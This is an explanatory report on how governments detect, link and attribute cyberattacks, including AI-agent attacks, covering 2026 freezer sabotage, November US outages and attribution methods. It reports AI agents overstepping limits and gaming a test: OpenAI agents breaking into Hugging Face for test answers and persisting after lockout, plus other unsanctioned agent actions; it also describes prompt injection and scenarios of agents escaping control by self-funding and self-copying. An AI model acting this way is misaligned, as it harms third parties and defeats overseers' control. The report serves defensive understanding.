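# How governments detect, attribute and name attacks carried out by AI systems

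## What counts as an AI attack, and what governments have to decide

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, disrupt or damage a computer system without its owner's permission. Until recently, a government that suspected one could assume that a person was behind it. That assumption stopped being safe in 2026, when AI systems broke into real organisations, sometimes on hackers' instructions and sometimes without anyone telling them to. Governments therefore have to work out, often quickly and from partial evidence, whether an AI system played any part in a failure and, if so, who is responsible.

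Take a week in which a bank, an airline and a ministry all lose their computer systems. The United States came close to this in November 2026, when systems failed within days of one another at JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the National Security Agency (NSA), though officials put the failures down to separate faults, according to The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026). A government in that position has five things to decide:

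1. Is it hostile? Faulty updates, ageing equipment and plain mistakes also bring systems down, and in the first hours an intrusion can look much the same.
2. Is it one campaign? Three failures may have three causes. They may also have a supplier in common, or an attacker.
3. Who or what did it? The answer may be a criminal group, a foreign intelligence service, a company whose software misbehaved, or nobody.
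4. What should the government call it? Accident, crime, act of a foreign state and armed attack are labels that bring different laws and different agencies into play.
5. What should it do? The choices run from repair to arrests, sanctions and, at the extreme, military force.

The decisions rarely come in that order. Engineers have to disconnect and restore systems before anyone knows the cause. Arrests and sanctions can wait, and they depend heavily on the third answer. A government that mistakes a bad update for a foreign attack may retaliate against a country that did nothing. If it mistakes an attack for a bad update, it leaves an intruder inside the network.

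Even the word "hostile" fits some AI cases badly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, to look for information that would get them through a test, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Nobody had set out to harm the company, but it was still a break-in, so the more useful first question is whether someone or something got in without permission.

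### Agents, incidents, campaigns and attribution

An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it. The operator is often the developer, as OpenAI was in July, but not always. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was running two agents, one on an Anthropic model and one on an OpenAI model, when the agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to The Week's *How worried should we be about rogue AI agents?*.

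In computer security, an incident is an event that endangers a system or the information on it. Older definitions treat the AI system as the target. SecurityWeek reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) built an exercise around events that threaten "the confidentiality, integrity, or availability of the AI system" or of systems linked to it, meaning events that leak secrets, change data or stop the service. By May 2026, the list of roles had grown. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes AI as a victim but also as a deceiver, which attackers can use to make phishing messages more convincing and defenders can use to lure intruders into a decoy.

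In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA added a category for incidents caused by the AI system itself. In these "control incidents", one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits their operator set. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that a control incident can also be a cybersecurity incident, since an agent that breaches its limits may go on to compromise somebody else's system. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment has caused a control incident without hacking anything. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering a similar split in its general guidance, with one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

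An AI attack is an attack carried out wholly or mostly by AI agents. The term excludes attacks on AI, such as human burglars stealing a company's AI model.

A campaign is a set of incidents that the same actor caused for the same purpose. If two gangs exploit the same flaw in the same week, their attacks are not one campaign, because the actors are different. A software supplier's mistake that affects a thousand customers is not a campaign either, because the supplier did not intend it. Investigators connect incidents by looking for indicators, which are traces such as an address, a file or a habit of working that turn up in more than one place.

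"Attribution" can mean three things. Technical attribution means using evidence to identify the machines, tools and people that produced an incident. Public attribution means a government openly naming the actor responsible. Legal attribution means treating an act as the act of a state under international law. A government can do one without the others. Its intelligence service may know whose servers an attack came from while ministers choose not to say so, and a minister may name a hacking group without claiming that any state is legally responsible for it. In the Hugging Face break-in, the technical evidence pointed to a company's own test, the company published its own account, and there was no state to attribute the act to.

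The two most serious labels, armed attack and armed conflict, come from international law. An armed attack is a use of force serious enough to permit self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. An armed conflict is a situation in which the law of war applies, whether between states or with an organised armed group. An AI system's involvement does not by itself make an incident either one.

### Five possible causes

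The bank, the airline and the ministry may not have been attacked. Their failures may be a coincidence, as US officials say of the November outages, or they may have a common cause, meaning one non-hostile source behind several of them. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows machines a configuration file containing one input for which its software had no defined action. The malfunction led airlines to cancel 3,000 flights, forced surgeries to be called off and disrupted emergency call centres, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Press CrowdStrike on July Failure, AI Dangers During House Hearing*. Unrelated sectors failed together because more than half of the thousand largest US companies used CrowdStrike. A case like this calls for repairs and a close review of how the supplier tests its changes.

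Human hackers with ordinary tools remain a familiar cause of attacks. The response is to fix the flaws they used, find them, and confront any government they work for. Phillips (2026), in *National intelligence director*, quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's Threat Intelligence Group, as saying that attackers mostly still exploit known flaws that owners have left open, but much faster and on a larger scale. If people and AI agents exploit the same flaws, investigators will not be able to tell from the method of entry which of them was responsible.

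In a human-directed AI attack, people choose the aim and AI agents do most of the work. The line between such attacks and ordinary hacking is blurred. Phillips also reports an FBI warning about hackers who use ARTEX, a program that relies on language models and was meant for authorised penetration testing, in which owners have their own systems attacked to find weak points. Whether using such a tool counts as an AI attack depends on how much the person left to the software. The July 2026 intrusion into Taiwanese government systems, in which up to eight agents worked in parallel, is a clearer case. AI Central's newsletter *Agents Attack* takes its description from research by the Israeli security company Dream, so the details rest on one firm's account. In such attacks, a government would pursue the people as it would any hackers and also try to cut the agents off from the models and machines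 they run on.

An AI attack is uninstructed if neither the agent's operator nor an outside adversary told the agent to carry it out. The Hugging Face incident is the best known of many examples. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, all from training or evaluation. About half of the actions reached an outside party. The executive also estimates a total of over 80, which is harder to check. In such cases, a government can help most by contacting the operator, who can shut the agents down, preserve the logs and warn the owners of other systems the agents entered.

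The US agencies use "uninstructed" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. An outsider can turn an agent against a third party by hiding commands in a web page or document that the agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. The agencies treat what the agent then does as instructed, because an adversary instructed it. This makes sense if the aim is to learn whether the agent itself departed from its task. It is less useful to victims, who see the same intrusion either way and usually have no access to the records that would show whether the agent was instructed. The Mitiga executive calls this a blind spot in the agencies' document.

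The fifth and last cause is an AI system that no one controls any longer, in the sense that nobody is left who can switch it off. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses a broader definition. It defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Read generously, that could include the July break-in, since OpenAI's oversight failed for days. According to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, which draws on a paper by researchers in Singapore and Berkeley, an agent that nobody could switch off might have to earn money, hold it in a digital wallet to which it alone had the keys, buy its own computing power and copy itself in order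 to persist. The July agents did none of these things.

This is the only one of the five causes without a documented case by early December 2026. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, wrote in October that AI systems had already broken into other people's systems and out of their own confinement, but that full escape remained hypothetical. Some people in the industry expect it soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, according to Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). Other specialists dispute the scenario behind this forecast. If a full escape did happen, a government would have no operator to contact and would have to go to the hosting companies, network operators and payment services the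 system was using, many of them probably abroad.

### Autonomy as a matter of degree

There is no sharp line between the causes, because an AI system can do more or less of an attack by itself. Four questions help classify a case: who chose the target, who planned the steps, who recovered when something failed, and who could stop it. For a traditional script, which is a fixed list of commands, the answer to all four is a person. If the script meets an obstacle its author did not foresee, it halts or repeats itself until someone rewrites it.

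With agents, the answers can differ. According to AI Central, people chose the Taiwanese government as a target, but the agents looked up suitable flaws themselves, changed tactics after failures and moved on to at least seven energy companies without further orders. In the Hugging Face attack, no person chose the target. After the company locked the agents out on 13 July, they carried on, turning back to OpenAI's own infrastructure. People could still stop them, however. ITWeb notes that someone else paid for every machine the agents used, and OpenAI began shutting them down on 19 July, after its monitoring had flagged the activity.

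A single score for how autonomous an attack was would therefore hide what a government needs to know. The choice of target bears on blame. Planning and recovery affect the traces an attack leaves, and so what investigators should search for. For the immediate response, who can stop the attack matters most.

Some specialists object to calling AI "rogue". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that their confinement was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blames the Hugging Face affair on negligence rather than a super-capable machine. Both have a point about where the goal came from, since OpenAI set the agents' task. But a person can set a task without ordering the break-in that an agent commits along the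 way, and the US agencies' definition depends on the action, whatever the ultimate goal. Negligence strengthens the case for holding the operator responsible, but the attack is still uninstructed.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of new technologies, told Gulf News that an agent might arrange to run on an outside provider's hardware without the knowledge of the people paying for that hardware. In this extreme case, the agent could still be working towards a goal that a human gave it, but the answer to the fourth question would have changed.

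### Why US documents say "super intelligence"

US government papers from late 2026 rarely use the term "AI". On 29 September President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump's stated reason was that the technology is "not artificial. It's very powerful", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The agencies' October document on agents therefore uses the term "SI control incident".

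For now, the new term means the same as "artificial intelligence" already did in US law. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* gives that definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define, which is broad enough to include a program that recommends films. The order alters no statute, places no duties on private companies and leaves earlier documents as they are, according to *What’s In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition. Only Congress can adopt one, and the order does not specify whether the proposal will become public. A new definition could change which systems fall under laws that now refer to artificial intelligence.

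Outside the US government, "superintelligence" usually has a much stronger meaning: a machine that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. The two meanings are easy to confuse in an emergency. The Daily Beast's *New Theory Emerges After Flight Disaster Goon’s Outage Chaos* reports that during the November outages, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that someone in the technology industry had said to him, "I believe it's SI". In the federal sense, the person was blaming a kind of software that many offices use every day. A viewer who knew only the older sense could have thought Mullin was suggesting that a machine smarter than any human had grounded the country's aircraft.

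## How separate incidents are linked into one campaign

If a bank, an airline and a ministry fail in the same week, someone has to compare their records to find out whether they suffered one attack or three unrelated faults, because each organization knows almost nothing about the others' failures. National cybersecurity agencies do part of this work. Private security companies do much of the rest, because victims hire them and their software already runs on thousands of customers' machines.

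### From scattered reports to a provisional name

Reports come from victims, from security firms that see the same oddity at several customers, and from sensors, which are programs that record network traffic or activity on a machine. Most early reports describe symptoms, such as a booking system that will not start, and very different causes can produce the same symptom.

Analysts collect indicators from the affected machines, including the addresses that a suspicious program contacted, the order in which an intruder typed commands and the hours when they typed them. They also compute a fingerprint of each malicious file, a short string that changes if even one character of the file changes. Agencies publish these details in files that other organisations can load into their own search tools. CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical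 Infrastructure*, an advisory on attacks against the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves, came with two such files.

Analysts then group incidents that share infrastructure, code, types of victim or working habits. In 2013 the security specialist David Bianco ranked such clues by how hard they are for an attacker to change. A file's fingerprint is trivial to change and an address is easy, while a custom-built tool may take weeks to replace and habits are the hardest to drop. A clue must also be rare to be strong evidence of a link. Two intruders who both try the manufacturer's default password may be unconnected, but two who use the same unpublished program, with the same spelling mistake in it, are very probably connected.

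Before settling on a group, analysts test whether the similarities could be explained by coincidence, a shared supplier, two gangs buying the same tool, or deliberate deception. In 2019, for example, British and US agencies reported that Turla, a Russian group, had taken over an Iranian group's tools and servers and was using them to spy on targets of its own. Analysts who grouped those intrusions by infrastructure alone would have blamed Iran.

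If the group passes these tests, analysts give it a provisional name. Microsoft uses "Storm" and a number for groups it has not yet identified, and the security company Mandiant uses "UNC", for "uncategorised". Each company names what it sees in its own customers' networks, so one group can end up with several names. CyberAv3ngers, a group that the US government ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, is also called Hydro Kitten, Storm-0784 and APT Iran, according to The National's *Inside Iran’s cyber-hacking operations* (2026). French agencies distinguish the pattern of activity from the people behind it. CERT-FR (2026), the French government's incident-response team, calls Turla an "intrusion set" operated by a centre of the Russian security service FSB, and the grouping could still be valid if the operator turned out to be someone else.

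A government may link incidents without attributing them. In a fact sheet on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), US agencies described a pattern of attacks on fuel-tank gauges but said the government had not yet attributed it to any state or group. An agency may also find incidents but no campaign. After US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, CISA warned of Iranian hackers but said it had seen no sign of "a coordinated campaign" in the United States attributable to Iran, according to Computer Weekly's *US CISA agency extends Iran cyber alert, warns of CNI threat*.

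### The Diamond Model

Sergio Caltagirone, Andrew Pendergast and Christopher Betz set out a widely used scheme for linking incidents in a 2013 paper, *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*. In every intrusion, they write, an adversary uses a capability (a malicious program or a technique) over some infrastructure (servers, addresses, accounts) against a victim. The model draws these four features as the corners of a diamond. An analyst who knows one feature can use it to find another, which the paper calls pivoting.

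In this invented case, a bank, an airline and a government ministry each suffer a system failure. The bank's investigators start at the victim corner of the Diamond Model, with a server that crashed on Tuesday. On it they find a program the bank never installed (the capability), which contacts a rented server abroad (the infrastructure). Public scans of the internet reveal two more servers with the same encryption certificate as the rented one. The national agency then asks other organisations whether any of their machines have contacted the three servers. The airline finds a connection from nine days before its failure. A hospital that had noticed nothing wrong also finds a connection. The ministry finds none, and its engineers trace its outage to a broken storage unit.

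The campaign consists of the attacks on the bank, the airline and the hospital. The ministry's outage, which had made the week look like an attack on the state, was a coincidence. The adversary is still unidentified and may remain so unless investigators can learn who it is from the hosting company's payment records or an intelligence service.

The certificate is the weak point in this chain. Some hacking tools come with one built in, and every user who forgets to replace it has the same one. Careful analysts would count how many servers worldwide use that certificate before concluding that three of them belong to one person.

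Caltagirone and his co-authors stress that grouping also depends on what the analyst wants to know. Suppose a developer sells one program to five gangs. An analyst will find one group when asking who wrote the code, but five when asking who ran the intrusions. A government deciding whether it is under attack needs to know who ran the intrusions, but shared code, the easiest evidence to find, mostly helps identify who wrote the program.

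### SolarWinds: one company's investigation

In late 2020, staff at FireEye, a US security company, noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account to receive login codes. The employee said the phone was not his. Investigators found that intruders had stolen the tools FireEye used to test its customers' defences. They traced the earliest sign of the intrusion to a server running Orion, a network-management program from the Texas company SolarWinds. They took the program apart and found hidden code in an update that SolarWinds had digitally signed.

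That made one company's break-in a problem for everyone who had installed the update. FireEye published its findings and indicators on 13 December, and CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect Orion the same day. SolarWinds said fewer than 18,000 customers had the tainted update, but the intruders had exploited only a small part of them. To find out which, researchers used the internet lookups that the hidden code made. After lying dormant for up to two weeks, the code looked up addresses under a single domain and encoded the name of the victim's network in each lookup. Anyone with records of those lookups could decode the names. By February 2021, the White House had counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the intruders had exploited.

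Microsoft reported in January 2021 that the SolarWinds intruders had prepared their later tools separately for each machine, with new file names and server addresses, so that one discovery would not lead to the next. The compromised SolarWinds update still linked most of the known victims. CISA's acting head said that about 30% had no direct connection to SolarWinds, so grouping by the update alone would have missed them. FireEye called the intruders UNC2452 months before the US government formally blamed Russia.

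The case also shows that discovering a campaign can depend heavily on one alert employee. The intruders had been inside some networks since the spring, and the other victims had no indicators to search for until FireEye published them.

### When a cluster is only a coincidence

Officials often have to judge whether incidents are linked before anyone has examined the machines involved, when they have only the timing to go on. If five large systems fail in a week, for example, officials need to know how often such systems normally fail to judge whether that number is unusual.

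Suppose that major outages happen independently of one another, at an average of m a week. The Poisson formula, the standard one for counts of independent events, gives the chance of five or more in a given week:

P(5 or more) = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6 + m⁴/24)

At 0.5 outages a week the chance is about 0.02%, and at 2 a week it is about 5%. Suppose also that a coordinated attack begins in one week out of 10,000 and would be certain to produce such a cluster. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a cluster is an attack, where p is the prior probability of an attack and q the chance of a cluster without one:

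P(attack, given a cluster) = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

| Average outages a week | Chance of five or more without an attack | Chance clusters in 10,000 weeks | Probability that a cluster is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.017% | 1.7 | 37% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 527 | 0.2% |

The fourth column follows from the third. There is one attack in 10,000 weeks. If chance produces fewer than two clusters in that time, a cluster deserves real alarm. If chance produces more than 500, the attack is one case among hundreds of false ones, even though the five outages look the same on television in both cases.

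The two answers also depend on the prior probability of an attack, which nobody knows. If there is one attack in 1,000 weeks instead of 10,000, they rise to 85% and 2%. Governments can at least measure the rate of ordinary failure. In February 2026, 46% of the incidents that French health-care bodies reported had no malicious origin, according to CERT Santé's *Indicateur sur l’origine des incidents déclarés pour le mois de février* (2026). They included software bugs, power cuts, lost telephone links and human error.

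Clusters of outages are more common than the formula predicts, because real outages are not independent. Organisations that share a supplier can go down together, as CrowdStrike's customers did in 2024. If the calmer of the two worlds also has a supplier failure that knocks out five large systems once in 500 weeks, or about once in ten years, the probability of attack falls from 37% to about 4%.

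People also tend to choose the pattern after seeing the data. A commentator who is struck by five failed hospitals would have been just as struck by five ports or five airlines. If there are 50 such categories, each averaging 0.5 outages a week, any one category should have five or more outages in only one week out of 5,800, but at least one of the 50 will have such a week in about 36% of years. People can even invent the category afterwards. The victims of the US outages of November 2026 were a bank, an airline and an intelligence agency, which can be grouped mainly because they failed at the same time.

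Evidence from the machines can make an attack probable even when the initial odds are low. In the example with two outages a week, suppose investigators find the same unknown program at all five victims. If that clue is 1,000 times more likely under an attack than under coincidence, the probability of an attack rises from 0.2% to about 66%.

### What AI agents change

Analysts link incidents using traces that have mostly come from people, who reuse code because writing it takes work and who repeat habits without noticing. Both assumptions are less reliable when AI agents carry out the attacks.

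If many hackers run the same public agent program, such as the ARTEX tool the FBI has warned about, their intrusions will share the program's order of steps, phrasing of commands and names for temporary files, so unrelated hackers will look like one actor. Investigators had a similar problem with Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for testing defences that both criminals and state hackers copied. They learned that its presence alone did not show that two intrusions were the work of the same actor. Agents make the problem harder because they also make decisions that analysts used to read as a person's style.

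Different companies' agents may also run on the same underlying model and so break into systems in similar ways without any common plan. Their incidents might look like one campaign in the files, but the similarity would come from the model's training.

The opposite mistake is to see several actors where there is one. The SolarWinds intruders rebuilt their tools for each machine by hand, which took skill and patience. An agent can write a new program for every target, choose a different way in and work at any hour in any language. The changes that Bianco ranks as hardest for an attacker become easy, so one actor's intrusions may have no tool or habit in common.

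Some features of an attacker's operations remain hard to vary from one incident to the next. Someone has to pay for the servers and for access to a model, and the attacker's goals determine which organisations to attack and what to take from them. In the Diamond Model's terms, infrastructure and victims become more useful for linking incidents, and capability becomes less useful. The company that supplies the model may have the best evidence, because its logs can show that one customer was behind twenty dissimilar break-ins. Victims do not have those logs, and an agent that runs on a downloaded model may leave none with any supplier.

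### The refrigeration attacks of 2026

Several people publicly used these methods to link different parts of a series of attacks on commercial freezers. The strength of their evidence varied widely.

In late August, food spoiled overnight in grocery stores on US military bases. A recently created blog, Signal and Silence, reported the failures together on 28 August and raised the possibility of sabotage, according to Reuters' *Pentagon treating military base freezer malfunctions as suspected cyberattack, officials say*. Reuters later counted at least six affected stores from the bases' own Facebook posts and web pages. Freezers break down all the time, and the count includes only bases that posted. How the freezers failed was more informative. Fort Huachuca in Arizona wrote that its freezer had gone into defrost mode and heated the food, which is an unusual way for a freezer to fail. Reuters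 established this for only one store or so. By late October, investigators were treating the failures as a suspected hack. On 9 November the Pentagon had still not officially called them a cyberattack, according to MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026).

On the night of 11 October, hackers changed the defrost settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 sites in France, spoiling food and starting at least 15 fires. The victims included competing chains such as Carrefour, Leclerc and Intermarché, so the obvious link was their equipment. The national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, issued an alert on 12 October and listed Danfoss and Copeland controllers among those compromised (Global Security Mag, *incident de sécurité ciblant les contrôleurs à distance des installations de réfrigération*, 2026).

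It took until 9 November for France to name an actor. A joint centre of its cyber, military and intelligence agencies blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that also works under the name CyberAv3ngers. The published evidence has four main parts:

- **Infrastructure.** The attackers' servers had also served to scout industrial equipment made by Schneider Electric, and the attackers hit Schneider equipment at small French hydroelectric plants at the same time as the freezers, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques* (2026).
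- **Method.** The intrusions matched the pattern of earlier ones by the same unit, according to Reuters' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*.
- **Publicity.** CyberbanNews, a propaganda outlet associated with the unit, publicised the operation from 13 October, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir saboté les frigos de 700 supermarchés* (2026) reported.
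- **Language and location.** Investigators found traces of Farsi in the attack infrastructure. The Paris prosecutor also cited addresses of devices in Iran, as Ronald and Bairin (2026), in *France blames Iran for ‘unprecedented’ supermarket fridge cyberattack*, reported for CNN.

The infrastructure is the strongest evidence because it ties the attack to older activity the agencies already knew about, provided they had identified that activity correctly. The other evidence is easier to fake. A propaganda outlet can claim an attack that is already in the news, and a competent impostor can plant Farsi or route traffic through Iran. But an impostor would have had to do all of it at once, which supports the French conclusion. Microsoft had privately tied Iran to the attack at least two weeks earlier, according to Reuters' sources, but it is unclear whether Microsoft relied on separate evidence.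 Iran rejected the accusation as "baseless and malicious", according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026).

A second wave on the night of 1 November hit more than 115 stores in six countries, according to an early count relayed in Abasto's *FBI Warns of Supermarket Freezer Hacks, Urges 8 Fixes*. The list of countries later grew. A European Commission spokesperson said that these were not isolated incidents, according to Fakti.bg's *EC warns*, but did not claim that one actor was behind them. The spokesperson left it to national investigators to establish who was responsible and whether the method was the same everywhere.

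Security specialists were readier to link the attacks. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) describes a single campaign in two waves. However, Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026) points out that the French report does not cover the November attacks. Libnanews' *Hybrid war in Europe* (2026) makes the best case for caution, arguing that similar dates, equipment and effects suggest one campaign, but that several attackers may target the same badly protected device. Many such devices were within reach. Abasto cites a count of at least 4,500 Danfoss web interfaces visible online on 13 October, when it was already widely known what attackers could do with them. The flaws in Copeland's controllers were also already known, since researchers had told the company about them in November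 2025, according to the trade site Cooling Post.

The equipment targeted may even be evidence against a link between the two attacks. The security company Censys associates Danfoss products with the October attack and Copeland's with the November one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026). ANSSI's list names both manufacturers but doesn't separate them by date. A change of target could mean a new attacker, or the same one moving on after Danfoss's customers had disconnected their machines.

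Belgian ministers disagreed about how strongly the evidence tied Iran to the cyberattacks on Belgian supermarkets. The Brussels Times' *Iran-linked hackers suspected in cyberattacks on Belgian supermarkets* (2026) quotes Interior Minister Bernard Quintin as saying on 12 November that the security services had found "indications suggesting possible links with known Iranian actors". That evening he called Iran "very likely" responsible, a much stronger claim than his first statement supports. Foreign Minister Maxime Prévot thought the evidence insufficient for any conclusion, according to Reuters' *Belgian ministers at odds over Iran's alleged role in refrigerator cyberattacks* (2026). By 25 November nobody had yet blamed a particular group for the November attacks outside France, according to The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026).

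Omri Segev Moyal, who runs the Israeli incident-response firm Profero, made the broadest claim. He told NPR that the attackers had practised against Israel, tested their method in Europe and the United States and then unleashed it, according to KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026). He had first-hand evidence for the Israeli part of this claim, because his firm had investigated the destruction of freezers at an Israeli food plant in May. The French report also links the Israeli attack to Shahid Kaveh, because it lists Cyber Isnaad Front, the name attached to that attack, among Shahid Kaveh's cover names. Investigators were still examining whether the US failures were part of the same campaign.

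Moyal also believes that AI helped the attackers, because they tried more configurations in a short time than people could have. That speed rules out manual entry, but an ordinary script can be just as fast. He also observed that the attackers moved very quickly from playing with the system to fully understanding it. This fits AI assistance better, though it would also fit an engineer who had the manual. None of the four kinds of French evidence is relevant to whether the attackers used AI.

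### Who receives the reports, and what they miss

In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) provides for central reporting to CISA. Covered companies must report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The duty takes effect only when CISA issues a final rule. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later postponed its target for the final version to May 2026. The proposal exempts most small businesses. Other reports go elsewhere. Listed companies disclose material incidents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, many victims go to the FBI, and military investigators took the commissary case. In their refrigeration warning of 5 November 2026, CISA and its partners recommended that operators report suspicious activity to CISA or the FBI, according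 to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems*.

The European Union's NIS2 directive requires the organisations it covers to report significant incidents to national authorities. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. When an incident crosses borders, the national authority must tell the other affected member states and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Otherwise ENISA receives anonymised summaries every three months, which is far too slow to link incidents that happen weeks apart.

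A butcher whose cold room heated up in the freezer attacks might have had no duty to tell anyone, because NIS2 mostly leaves out small firms and, in the food sector, covers wholesalers and industrial producers but not shops as such. Manufacturers see more of these incidents, and since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required them to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. The Commission, ENISA and Europol reminded them of this duty after the second wave, as WAM's *الاتحاد الأوروبي يدعو لتأمين أنظمة التبريد بعد موجة هجمات سيبرانية* (2026) reported.

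In November, officials held emergency meetings to pool what they knew, one with ENISA and Europol and another through CyCLONe, the member states' network for large cyber crises, according to UA.News' *European Commission convenes meetings over cyberattacks on refrigeration systems*. ENISA's director, Juhan Lepassaar, later said that the incidents had exposed operational gaps and a need to exchange information quickly, as quoted in Antena 3's *După frigidere, urmează electrocasnicele*. In January 2026, the Commission had already proposed amending NIS2 and strengthening ENISA, according to EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (2026).

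Reporting deadlines don't help when the victim mistakes an attack for a breakdown. ENISA based its 2025 threat report on nearly 4,900 incidents that had become public or that member states and partners had passed on, according to SecurityWeek's *Many Attacks Aimed at EU Targeted OT, Says Cybersecurity Agency*. Someone first had to recognise each of these as an incident. A shopkeeper whose freezer has warmed up calls a repairman, who resets the controller. The controller may keep no usable log, so the reset can erase the only record that could have linked the shop to 700 others.

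## The US outages of November 2026: deciding that there was no attack

The shopkeepers in the freezer attacks mistook sabotage for a breakdown. US officials risked making the opposite mistake in November 2026, when systems failed at six large organisations in six days and many Americans suspected an attack.

There was good reason to suspect an attack. France had blamed Iran for the freezer sabotage on 9 November, and the FBI issued its ARTEX warning on 13 November, the day flights stopped. The insurance company Marsh said its clients had reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, more than double the number in the last two weeks of May, according to Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026). But by 18 November the US government had concluded that there was no attack. It was probably right, though the public evidence was far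 better for some of the failures than for others.

### Six failures in six days

Microsoft's email and Teams services failed on Thursday 12 November. The cause was a defect in a change that Microsoft had begun rolling out in July, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which summarises the company's incident report. The change caused no problems for more than three months, but under certain heavy loads the defect could freeze the gateway servers that direct traffic to Microsoft's services. Microsoft's tests missed it because they used older machines with fewer processor cores, on which the problem was milder.

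Early on 12 November, while about 14% of capacity was out of service, an automated system moved Teams traffic onto gateways that also handled email. When North American demand peaked, servers began to freeze, the system passed their work to others, and those froze too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in North America had stopped responding. A mechanism that should have contained the failure did not work, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Microsoft declared the incident over on 14 November.

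On Friday 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide because radar and communications had become unreliable. The ground stop lasted more than four hours and was the longest since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, disrupting travel for over 1.5 million people, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*.

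On Monday 16 November, United Airlines had trouble with several applications its pilots use, including crew messaging, and about 150 flights left late. The same day, a fault at JPMorgan Chase delayed online transactions at several large banks. JPMorgan blamed a "software bug", according to ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026).

On Tuesday 17 November an internal update at Apple disrupted Apple Pay, the App Store and iCloud. A classified internal network at the NSA also slowed down during what the agency called scheduled routine maintenance. The NSA said its most important systems kept working.

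Some of these failures were small. Only a few thousand of Apple's hundreds of millions of users reported problems, and ABC News also listed a fault that kept Marriott customers from signing in to their accounts. After the ground stop, journalists were probably reporting failures they would have ignored a week earlier.

### What officials said, and when

Officials became more certain as the week went on. On the night of the ground stop, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that it didn't look like a cyberattack but that nothing was certain yet, according to Ma (2026), in *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have hit the FAA*. Over the weekend, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the intelligence agencies, the FBI and CISA had conferred and had seen none of the chatter or "footprints" that normally accompany an attack. Duffy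 blamed the installation of a router but left open the possibility that the FBI would find something else. He did not suspect the technician of sabotage, but said that investigators did not yet know the root cause.

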